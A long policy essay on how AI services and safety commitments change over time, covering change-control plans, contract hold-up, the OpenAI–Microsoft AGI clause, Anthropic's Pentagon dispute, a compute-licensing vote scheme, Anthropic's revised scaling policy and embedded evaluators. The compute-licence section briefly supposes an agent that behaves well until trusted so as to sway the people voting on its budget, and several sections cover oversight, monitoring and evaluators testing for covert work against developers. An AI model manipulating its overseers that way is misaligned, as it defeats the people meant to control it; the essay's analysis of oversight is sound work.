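Both sets of rules can fail to cover the growth in sessions, even though the same error rate then affects far more patients each day. They can also fail to cover longer runs if these happen simply because the clerks interrupt the assistant less.

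The EU also has a transitional rule that depends explicitly on design. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the grace period in Article 111(2) for systems already in use when the high-risk rules start. The Act generally applies to those systems only once their design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore install an assistant just before the deadline and let its use grow a thousandfold without coming under the high-risk rules. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline, so the health authority could not rely on the grace period forever.

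The EU's definition of a system's intended purpose offers a partial remedy because it includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states in its instructions. If the supplier wrote that it had assessed the assistant for up to 10,000 sessions a day, with a clerk approving each cancellation, then running more sessions or removing the clerk's approval would at least fall outside the stated conditions, and might also count as a change of purpose. But a supplier that wants to sell more sessions has little reason to write such a limit unless the customer asks for one.

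### Systems whose changes nobody can list

The assistant's supplier often can't say what next year's general-purpose model will do differently, since the model's developer may not know until testing, whereas an X-ray manufacturer can say that it will add a second scanner. A plan that promised "a better model" would be too vague for the FDA. For mental health devices that use generative AI, Guerrieri's slides leave open how specific planned changes can be and what limits automatic updates need. The EU has a related difficulty because, as CERRE points out, general-purpose systems usually have no first assessment of a defined purpose to compare the changed system with.

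A plan could instead limit what the system may do and how badly it may perform, whatever changes inside it. The FDA already suggests boundaries for automatic updates. A plan for the assistant might use these:

| Subject | Limit | How the authority applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Books free slots; cancels only with a clerk's approval | The calendar software refuses anything else |
| Accuracy | At most 1% wrong drafts, overall and in each language | Staff check new sessions before each full release |
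| Serious errors | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions | 30,000 sessions without one before each full release |
| Volume | Ten times the number of sessions at the last review | The software stops accepting more |
| Unattended work | Four hours | The software pauses until a person has read the log |

The requirement of 30,000 clean sessions follows from the rule of three. The pilot would have needed 300 days to collect them. At a million sessions a day, the authority could send 3% of them to the new model and collect enough in one day, as long as staff could tell which sessions had gone wrong. In this respect, a large service can test updates more easily than a small one.

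Test results become less reliable as the supplier makes more attempts. Suppose a model that is not good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier submits 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The authority should therefore limit the number of attempts and use fresh sessions for each. It should also compare each update with the version it first approved. If each update were allowed to be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could reduce accuracy by five points without any of them failing. CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for EU law, a periodic check on whether many small changes add up to a substantial one, but warns that this would mean extra work.

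Limits on permissions deserve more trust than limits on performance. Tests catch only the failures they are designed to detect, as OpenAI learned with its long-running model. The calendar software, by contrast, will block an unapproved cancellation whatever the new model does. But permissions alone wouldn't stop the assistant from repeatedly postponing patients who need long appointments, so the authority would also need a limit on how long those patients wait. This kind of plan works best for narrow services. For an agent that can use a web browser and a company's whole computer system, nobody could write a complete set of limits, and a major new model would still justify a new approval.

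An update can also stay within every approved limit and still cause problems in other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates the scores under an approved plan, which makes them more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. The first supplier's plan should therefore name the systems that use its scores and require the supplier to warn their operators, who can test their own systems before the update arrives.

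## Renegotiating contracts when the system has changed

A change plan specifies which updates the supplier may release, but the contract sets what the health authority pays and who bears the cost of mistakes, and the two sides wrote that contract for a pilot. Suppose the pilot's fee was €100,000 and the supplier's liability is still capped at that amount. If one session in 1,000 ends in an error that costs €50 to put right, errors cost about €1,800 a year at the pilot's volume. At a million sessions a day, they cost €50,000 a day and reach the cap in two days.

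### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what happens in every situation. Sometimes nobody foresaw a situation, or writing a term for it would have cost too much. Sometimes both sides can see that something has changed, but neither could prove it to a court. This last problem is common with AI, because a supplier and its customer may both know that a model has become far more capable but have no agreed way to measure the change.

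The parties can fill the gaps later by renegotiating, but by then one of them may depend on the other. Suppose the assistant costs the supplier €4 million a year to run at full volume, and a rival offers the same service for €5 million. At first, any price between €4 million and €5 million suits both the authority and the supplier. If they split the difference, the authority pays €4.5 million. Two years later, the authority has reorganised its staff around the assistant, and switching would cost it €3 million. It would now pay up to €8 million for another year rather than leave, so splitting the difference again would give a price of €6 million.

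In general, with an equal split,

price = (c + r + s) / 2

where c is the supplier's cost, r the rival's price and s the customer's cost of switching. Economists call this use of the other side's dependence hold-up. A contract that cut the switching cost to €1 million would lower the price to €5 million, even if the authority never left. Real bargains are rarely split so evenly, but the customer's position still worsens as s rises.

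Hold-up can affect any term, including safeguards. An authority that can't leave its supplier may also fail to get a higher liability cap or a stricter suspension rule. Suppliers can be held up too. If a supplier builds software that works only with one authority's calendar, that authority can demand a discount once the work is done. A supplier that expects this may not build the software.

### Clauses that allow for change

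| Clause | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The contract ends on a set date, and the parties need a new agreement to continue | A dependent customer may have to accept whatever the supplier offers |
| Reopener | A stated event obliges the parties to renegotiate certain terms | They may talk and agree on nothing |
| Sunset | One term or permission lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it | If the term was a safeguard, forgetting to renew it removes the protection |
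| Most-recent-version clause | The contract refers to the latest version of a document, such as the supplier's usage policy | Whoever writes the document can change the contract alone |
| Exit and data return | The supplier hands over the customer's data in a usable format and keeps the service running during the move | The handover may fail if nobody has tested it |
| Named expert | An outsider whom both sides accept decides whether an event has occurred | The expert needs a clear question and access to the evidence |

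A sunset clause would have suited the assistant's write access to the calendar. If the permission had expired every six months, someone would have had to decide whether to renew it.

A reopener needs more detail, because a duty to negotiate is not a duty to agree. The authority's clause might work like this:

1. Daily sessions reach ten times their number when the parties last agreed terms. If they dispute the count, the named expert settles it within a week.
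2. The parties have 60 days to renegotiate the liability cap, the suspension rule and the price. Volume can't grow during that time.
3. If they fail to agree, volume returns to the last agreed level, and the authority can leave with the supplier's help.

The last step influences the talks most because it determines what each side loses by refusing. If the old terms continued at the new volume, the supplier would have no reason to accept more liability. Returning to the old volume would cost the supplier revenue, but the authority's clerks would also have to answer the patients the system no longer handled.

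### OpenAI, Microsoft and a trigger nobody could measure

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement long included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition may be adequate for a statement of purpose, but it doesn't specify which work counts, which humans to compare with or how to test the systems.

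The companies reportedly tried a financial definition in 2023. According to a report in The Information that Willison cites, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence, though it is easier to measure. A company could earn that much from a popular product of modest ability, or lose money on a very capable system. The test also required only the ability to generate those profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

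Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. By then Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. The agreement announced that month (Microsoft, 2025) required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. In the same deal, Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation and received a stake of about 27%, while OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

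The panel lasted six months in that role, at most. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced new terms, set out by Microsoft (2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
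| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Access for other companies' software mainly through Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, though they normally launch first on Azure |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is the natural reading for the payments, and the announcement attaches no AGI condition to the licence either. But the contract is not public, so the panel might still have a role in Microsoft's rights to research methods.

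OpenAI had more alternatives by then. It had arranged in 2025 to use Google's cloud, and in February 2026 Amazon became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of its platform for AI agents and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Two months later OpenAI won the right to sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft got payments that no declaration could end early, and it stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. The result fits the theory of hold-up, in which a party gets better terms as leaving becomes easier. The companies instead cite the need for flexibility and predictability amid rapid innovation, and both explanations could be true.

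### What a date replaced

The AGI trigger was vague, and a lot of money depended on it. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would have ended once the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to recognise AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but Microsoft's announcement didn't specify its members, tests or deadline, and in February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. The panel also had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, so if OpenAI had preferred the existing terms, it could have built AGI without declaring it.

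The October agreement also contained a trigger that the companies could measure. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute limits set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Like the thresholds in law, such a limit would become outdated as training grew more efficient, but independent auditors could agree on whether a model exceeded it. The same is roughly true of the user and revenue limits in Kimi K2's licence.

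A date is easier still to check, and neither company can bring it forward or delay it, but it doesn't depend on what the system can do. In 2019 OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so the original clause kept its most powerful future systems out of a commercial deal. Under the April terms, though, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 whether OpenAI's models barely improve or come to outperform people at most work.

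Much of that protection had already ended in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The April announcement omits that phrase. If that condition was also dropped, the public terms no longer require the companies to reconsider anything when the technology changes.

The companies could have kept an event as a trigger and given it a smaller consequence. For example, if a model completed an agreed set of month-long research projects without help, they would have 60 days to renegotiate security and access, while the licence and the payments continued. Neither side would gain much from disputing whether a meeting was due. A company that liked the existing terms could still attend the meeting and concede nothing, so the clause would need a fallback, such as a pause on sharing new models with that ability.

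### Public buyers and changing AI services

A government can become dependent on a supplier, as any customer can, but it can also set standard terms for everyone who wants its business. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 on how US federal agencies should buy AI. It told agencies to write ongoing testing and monitoring into their contracts, to guard against dependence on one vendor, and to have vendors give notice before adding new AI features. Notice gives an agency time to test a feature, but the agency can refuse the feature or keep the old version only if its contract gives it that right.

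The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set its own terms for those systems. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to include a clause allowing "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

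A clause can fill the gaps in an incomplete contract by giving the buyer the final say on every lawful use that the contract doesn't mention. Economists call this the residual right of control. With such a clause, the buyer doesn't have to renegotiate whenever it finds a new use for the system, but the supplier gives up any say over uses that neither side foresaw.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

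Anthropic refused that clause. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In talks that began that autumn, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

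These limits existed only in writing. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't directly see how the Department used Claude. The national security version of the model recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic didn't have access to the scores.

Anthropic based its case on what Claude could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a contract that permits every lawful use is as outdated as the law it relies on. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

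Hegseth replied that the Department had many other vendors and that none would hold a veto over it. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic could alter the model and its guardrails. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which he said raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Department on similar grounds, arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

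When a renegotiation fails, each side can normally walk away, but Hegseth threatened Anthropic with more than the loss of its contract. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause, or he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Department or anyone affiliated with it. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Department formally designated it a supply chain risk and ordered Department staff to remove its products within 180 days. The long deadline suggests that the Department couldn't replace Claude quickly, even though it had other vendors.

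The designation rested on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law. The judge found that the Department was free to choose its AI supplier, but that the broad measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whereas the narrower one concerns an "adversary". The majority therefore didn't need to find malice.

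Updates were central to the second ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the national security model after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. It wrote that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A buyer that needs new versions therefore still depends on its supplier's choices, even if the supplier can't change the installed copy.

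A contract could reduce this dependence by letting the buyer test each new version before accepting it and keep using the previous one in the meantime. That would have addressed the fear that the model might be changed secretly, but not the dispute over who decides what the model is for. The court also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties completely instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

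Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law requires deliberate subversion and doesn't apply to a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same designation. Seventeen former national security officials similarly wrote in October that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Department dislikes can lead to a designation (reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The majority saw the designation as a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term that the Department considered essential.

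Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stands, and the Department can require its contractors to remove Claude.

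### Compute that expires unless people renew it

The people a system affects usually have no part in these negotiations. Patients don't sign the contract between the health authority and its supplier, and they can't reopen it. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose giving affected people control over an agent's compute. The agent would get a limited budget for a fixed period, and it would stop unless enough of these people supported another budget.

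One period has these steps:

1. An outside body certifies a ceiling on the agent's compute. The company that runs the agent, the deployer, commits to the levels of support that it will need and deposits a bond.
2. Verified people contribute a special currency, either to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent has none of this currency.
3. At the deadline, a formula converts the contributions on each side into a measure of support.
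4. If support is sufficient, the deployer receives a signed digital licence with a compute budget and an expiry date. The chip stops the agent when either runs out.
5. After the run, the chip's records show which model ran and how much compute it used. A separate process decides whether the agent caused harm, and people can challenge its finding.
6. If an authorised agent caused harm, the deployer loses the bond to the people harmed. If the agent was not authorised, contributors get their currency back, with a bonus for contributing early. The next period then begins.

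The formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. If the people on one side contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, that side's support is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Five supporters who contribute 4 each have a support of (5 × √4)² = 100. A single objector who contributes 36, more than the supporters' total of 20, has a support of only 36. The difference, 64, determines how much compute the agent receives, up to the certified ceiling.

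The agent needs a larger margin to start than to continue, so that small changes of opinion don't keep switching it on and off. Suppose it needs 50 to start and 20 to continue, and it starts with a margin of 64. If a second objector contributes 4 in the next period, the objectors' support rises to (6 + 2)² = 64 and the margin falls to 36, which is enough to continue. If a third objector also contributes 4, the objectors' support rises to 100 and the margin falls to 0, which is too low to continue. The paper recommends a pause and a review at that point instead of an instant shutdown.

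The formula also makes it necessary to verify identities. If the first objector split his 36 among 36 false accounts, his support would be 36² = 1,296. Chandra and his co-authors assume that some other system prevents this. They prove that, in the outcome they regard as efficient, the agent runs exactly when the breadth-weighted support is large enough. Their proof requires everybody to know how much everybody else gains or loses from the agent, which patients would rarely know.

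The deployer would accept these limits in return for protection from lawsuits, with its liability capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence. The paper acknowledges that this gives a company a reason to join only if it would otherwise face serious liability. The compensation rule also has a gap, because only people who contributed to halt the agent can receive a share of the bond. A patient who had never heard of the vote, or had supported the assistant, would get nothing for a wrongly cancelled appointment.

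Chandra and colleagues limit the scheme to agents that meet several conditions. The affected community must be identifiable and have standing to decide, with people on both sides of the question. The agent must operate repeatedly, do more when it has more compute, and cause only harm that is largely reversible and that somebody can verify. An agent that allocates a city's electricity fits well. They exclude:

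- consumer chatbots, which have no bounded community and could contribute to a catastrophe
- personal assistants, which serve one person
- weapons and anything else with irreversible effects
- trading agents that compete against others, which have no legitimate electorate

They rate public services as a medium fit because of cases like the appointment assistant. A compute budget would have limited its growth from 100 sessions a day to a million, but would have done little to restrict its write access, since cancelling an appointment takes hardly any compute.

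An agent could influence the people who vote on its budget, for example by behaving well until it has earned their trust. Chandra and colleagues consider this the deepest problem, and it is still unsolved. They suggest basing compensation on verified outcomes instead of opinion, but that doesn't stop the agent from influencing the vote. The appointment assistant would have an unusual opportunity to do so because it writes to its voters every day.

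## Who may revise the terms, and in which direction

Anyone who can correct a term can also weaken it. The health authority's assistant is suspended after ten wrong drafts, a limit that has become far too strict at 7 million sessions a week, so the authority needs somebody who can raise it. That person could also raise it because suspensions are embarrassing or because the supplier asked. The new limit might be the same either way, so the authority needs rules on who may change a term and what they must show first.

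The problem is worse with a frontier safety framework, because the developer can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the policy's best-known promise.

### What Anthropic withdrew and what it added

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

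The promise always had an exception, which grew over time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it through the footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent measures had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds.

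Version 3.0 removed the promise itself and changed much of what surrounded it.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that Anthropic can't reduce to an acceptable level | Pause, unless the exception applies | No general duty to pause |
| Security against state-backed theft of model weights | Anthropic's own duty at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
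| Existing safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons | In place | Anthropic keeps them whatever its rivals do |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A single, higher threshold, with safety projects as the response |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Regular Risk Reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

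Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, but it gave up promises about future models. Those promises matter most if capabilities keep growing.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models above its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 defined that threshold as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

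- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument. It must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

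If Anthropic and two rivals are about to reach the threshold and one rival is careless, neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Both duties also depend on evidence about other companies. Anthropic will often lack that evidence, and then neither duty applies.

Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic used this freedom when it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. So a company can slow down without a binding promise, but Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and nobody outside the company could have required either.

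The threshold has changed too. In April Anthropic specified that the threshold meant a doubling in the overall rate of progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model doesn't cross the threshold if the overall rate stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This is a reasonable way to detect runaway acceleration. But the same definition determines when Anthropic must delay and when outside review is required, so changing it can narrow both duties without altering their wording.

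### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes it mainly as fixing design faults and says he had pushed for it for about a year.

His first reason is that some of the targets were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting deployment just as severely. An ambitious but achievable goal had worked much better. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to certain jailbreaks (attempts to get around their safeguards) without the policy.

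This is a good reason to replace impossible targets, but it doesn't explain why achievable ones should carry no firm consequence. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its Roadmap goals, or to requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to stop work, so its staff felt enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

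People are under pressure when they take a measurement and also bear the consequences of the result. Anthropic could have removed that pressure by letting someone else take the measurement. In February, Karnofsky thought outside review was too experimental to rely on, and he had trouble finding organisations that were both competent and impartial. By October, METR had staff inside Anthropic, so that objection is now weaker.

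He also argues that a company that paused in what he calls the "grey zone" might look alarmist and persuade nobody. In this zone, a company can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic added safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. His argument seems right about pausing as a signal, but a pause can also prevent harm from the company's own model, whatever anyone else believes.

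Anthropic's official reason was competition. If careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but point out that it also supports much stronger regulation, which they thought Anthropic could have pursued more actively. The argument's strength also depends on the length of the pause. Anthropic lost part of a lead by pausing for six weeks, but it could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing for the years that Karnofsky had in mind.

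Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but write in their own names. They first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will drop their promises without adding the reports. Even so, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

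### People who had relied on the promise

Critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic presented the old one. A commenter on Karnofsky's post writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, they told him to hold the company to the policy's thresholds instead. He therefore regards the change as a broken promise.

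He complains that Anthropic staff dismissed people who said the old security targets were impossible to meet. He had long thought so himself, and he isn't asking Anthropic to meet them. This is one person's account, but Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic's defence is that the text always allowed revision. That would be enough for a contract between two companies with lawyers, but it is less convincing for a public promise, because most people hear about the promise from the company's staff and never read the footnotes. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser policy is worse. But a promise is useful to others because they can plan around it, and they lose that ability even when the revision is wise.

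Advance notice would have reduced the damage. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, as its rules allow. The process had already taken a year, so sixty days' notice would have lengthened it by about a sixth.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

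OpenAI starts with the stronger safeguards and may relax them when it has evidence about a rival. Anthropic used to do the same, but under version 3.0 it starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI has to keep the stronger safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't have to adopt them.

A different weakness of OpenAI's clause is that the least careful developer can lower the minimum for everyone. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the extra risk is meaningful. If ten developers used the same clause and each added a tenth of the original risk, each could call its own contribution small even though together they had doubled the risk.

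### Who can see, advise or stop

Several people and organisations now examine what these companies do, but few of them can prevent anything.

| Who | What they can see | What they can say | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports and the internal comments on them | Advice to the executives | Any change to the policy |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same, plus regular briefings | Advice on policy changes | The choice of an outside reviewer; a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks from rivals |
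| Outside reviewers of a Risk Report | The report, with almost no redactions | A public opinion | Nothing |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Public reports, without prior approval | Nothing |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Selected models, data, records and staff | Findings, with some limits on publication | Nothing |
| Readers of a change log | What changed, and the stated reason | Public criticism | Nothing |

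The trust gained most of its powers over outside review in version 3.2 (April 2026). It can now order a review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust therefore cannot directly veto another change like version 3.0, though it has indirect influence because Anthropic designed it to choose a growing share of the board.

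Change logs help outsiders see which way a policy is moving. In May 2025, Anthropic recorded that its next security standard no longer had to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor and explained that few employees could steal a model. That same month, it announced that it had put the standard into effect. Anyone can see this timing from the log, but only after the change has been made.

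The log also records changes in both directions. In July 2026 Anthropic agreed to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports, but it also stopped giving all regular-clearance staff the unredacted version, though at least 200 employees still receive it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that have been completed or changed, so readers can check whether the company made a goal easier before declaring success.

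Outside review adds a second judgement. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer who can publicly question the method is worth having even when the conclusion holds.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six people received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

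UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

The redaction terms matter because METR's earlier study of Anthropic's research speed, which was separate from this arrangement, lost most of its best evidence to redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended those redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and, more persuasively, that the details could help other developers speed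 up.

OpenAI's embedded assessors come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners, though he too thinks the access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

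Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, but the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking whichever account is right.

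Evaluators also need to be financially independent of the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

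None of these evaluators can halt a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A finding can still have an effect, but only if the board, customers or a regulator are willing to act on it.

### Audits, the accord and the law

Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers don't assess whether the results were safe, and if Anthropic weakens a procedure, the next reviewers will check compliance with the weaker version. An annual audit required by law, as in Illinois' SB 315, is harder to avoid because a company can't cancel it by rewriting its own policy.

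Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 and pledged in it to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment but no penalty, and the companies still largely control what outsiders can examine.

California law restricts revision a little. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But to meet its legal duties, Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode says the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. If he is right, the law does little to protect the policy's more ambitious promises.

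Only a government could give an outsider a general power to stop an AI deployment. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the EU market. Amodei's November 2026 proposal would also let regulators block training and internal use if they found the risks unacceptable. Calvin had argued that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress set an enormously high bar for such intervention. Regulators' power would therefore depend heavily on how a law defined unacceptable risk.

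### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

A company could also bind itself, or the health authority could bind its supplier, to a rule that terms can be tightened at once but loosened only with advance notice, published reasons and the consent of somebody outside. OpenAI's procedure for the most serious monitoring alerts already makes it easier to pause an activity than to continue it, since staff are expected to pause unless they can show that the alert is false.

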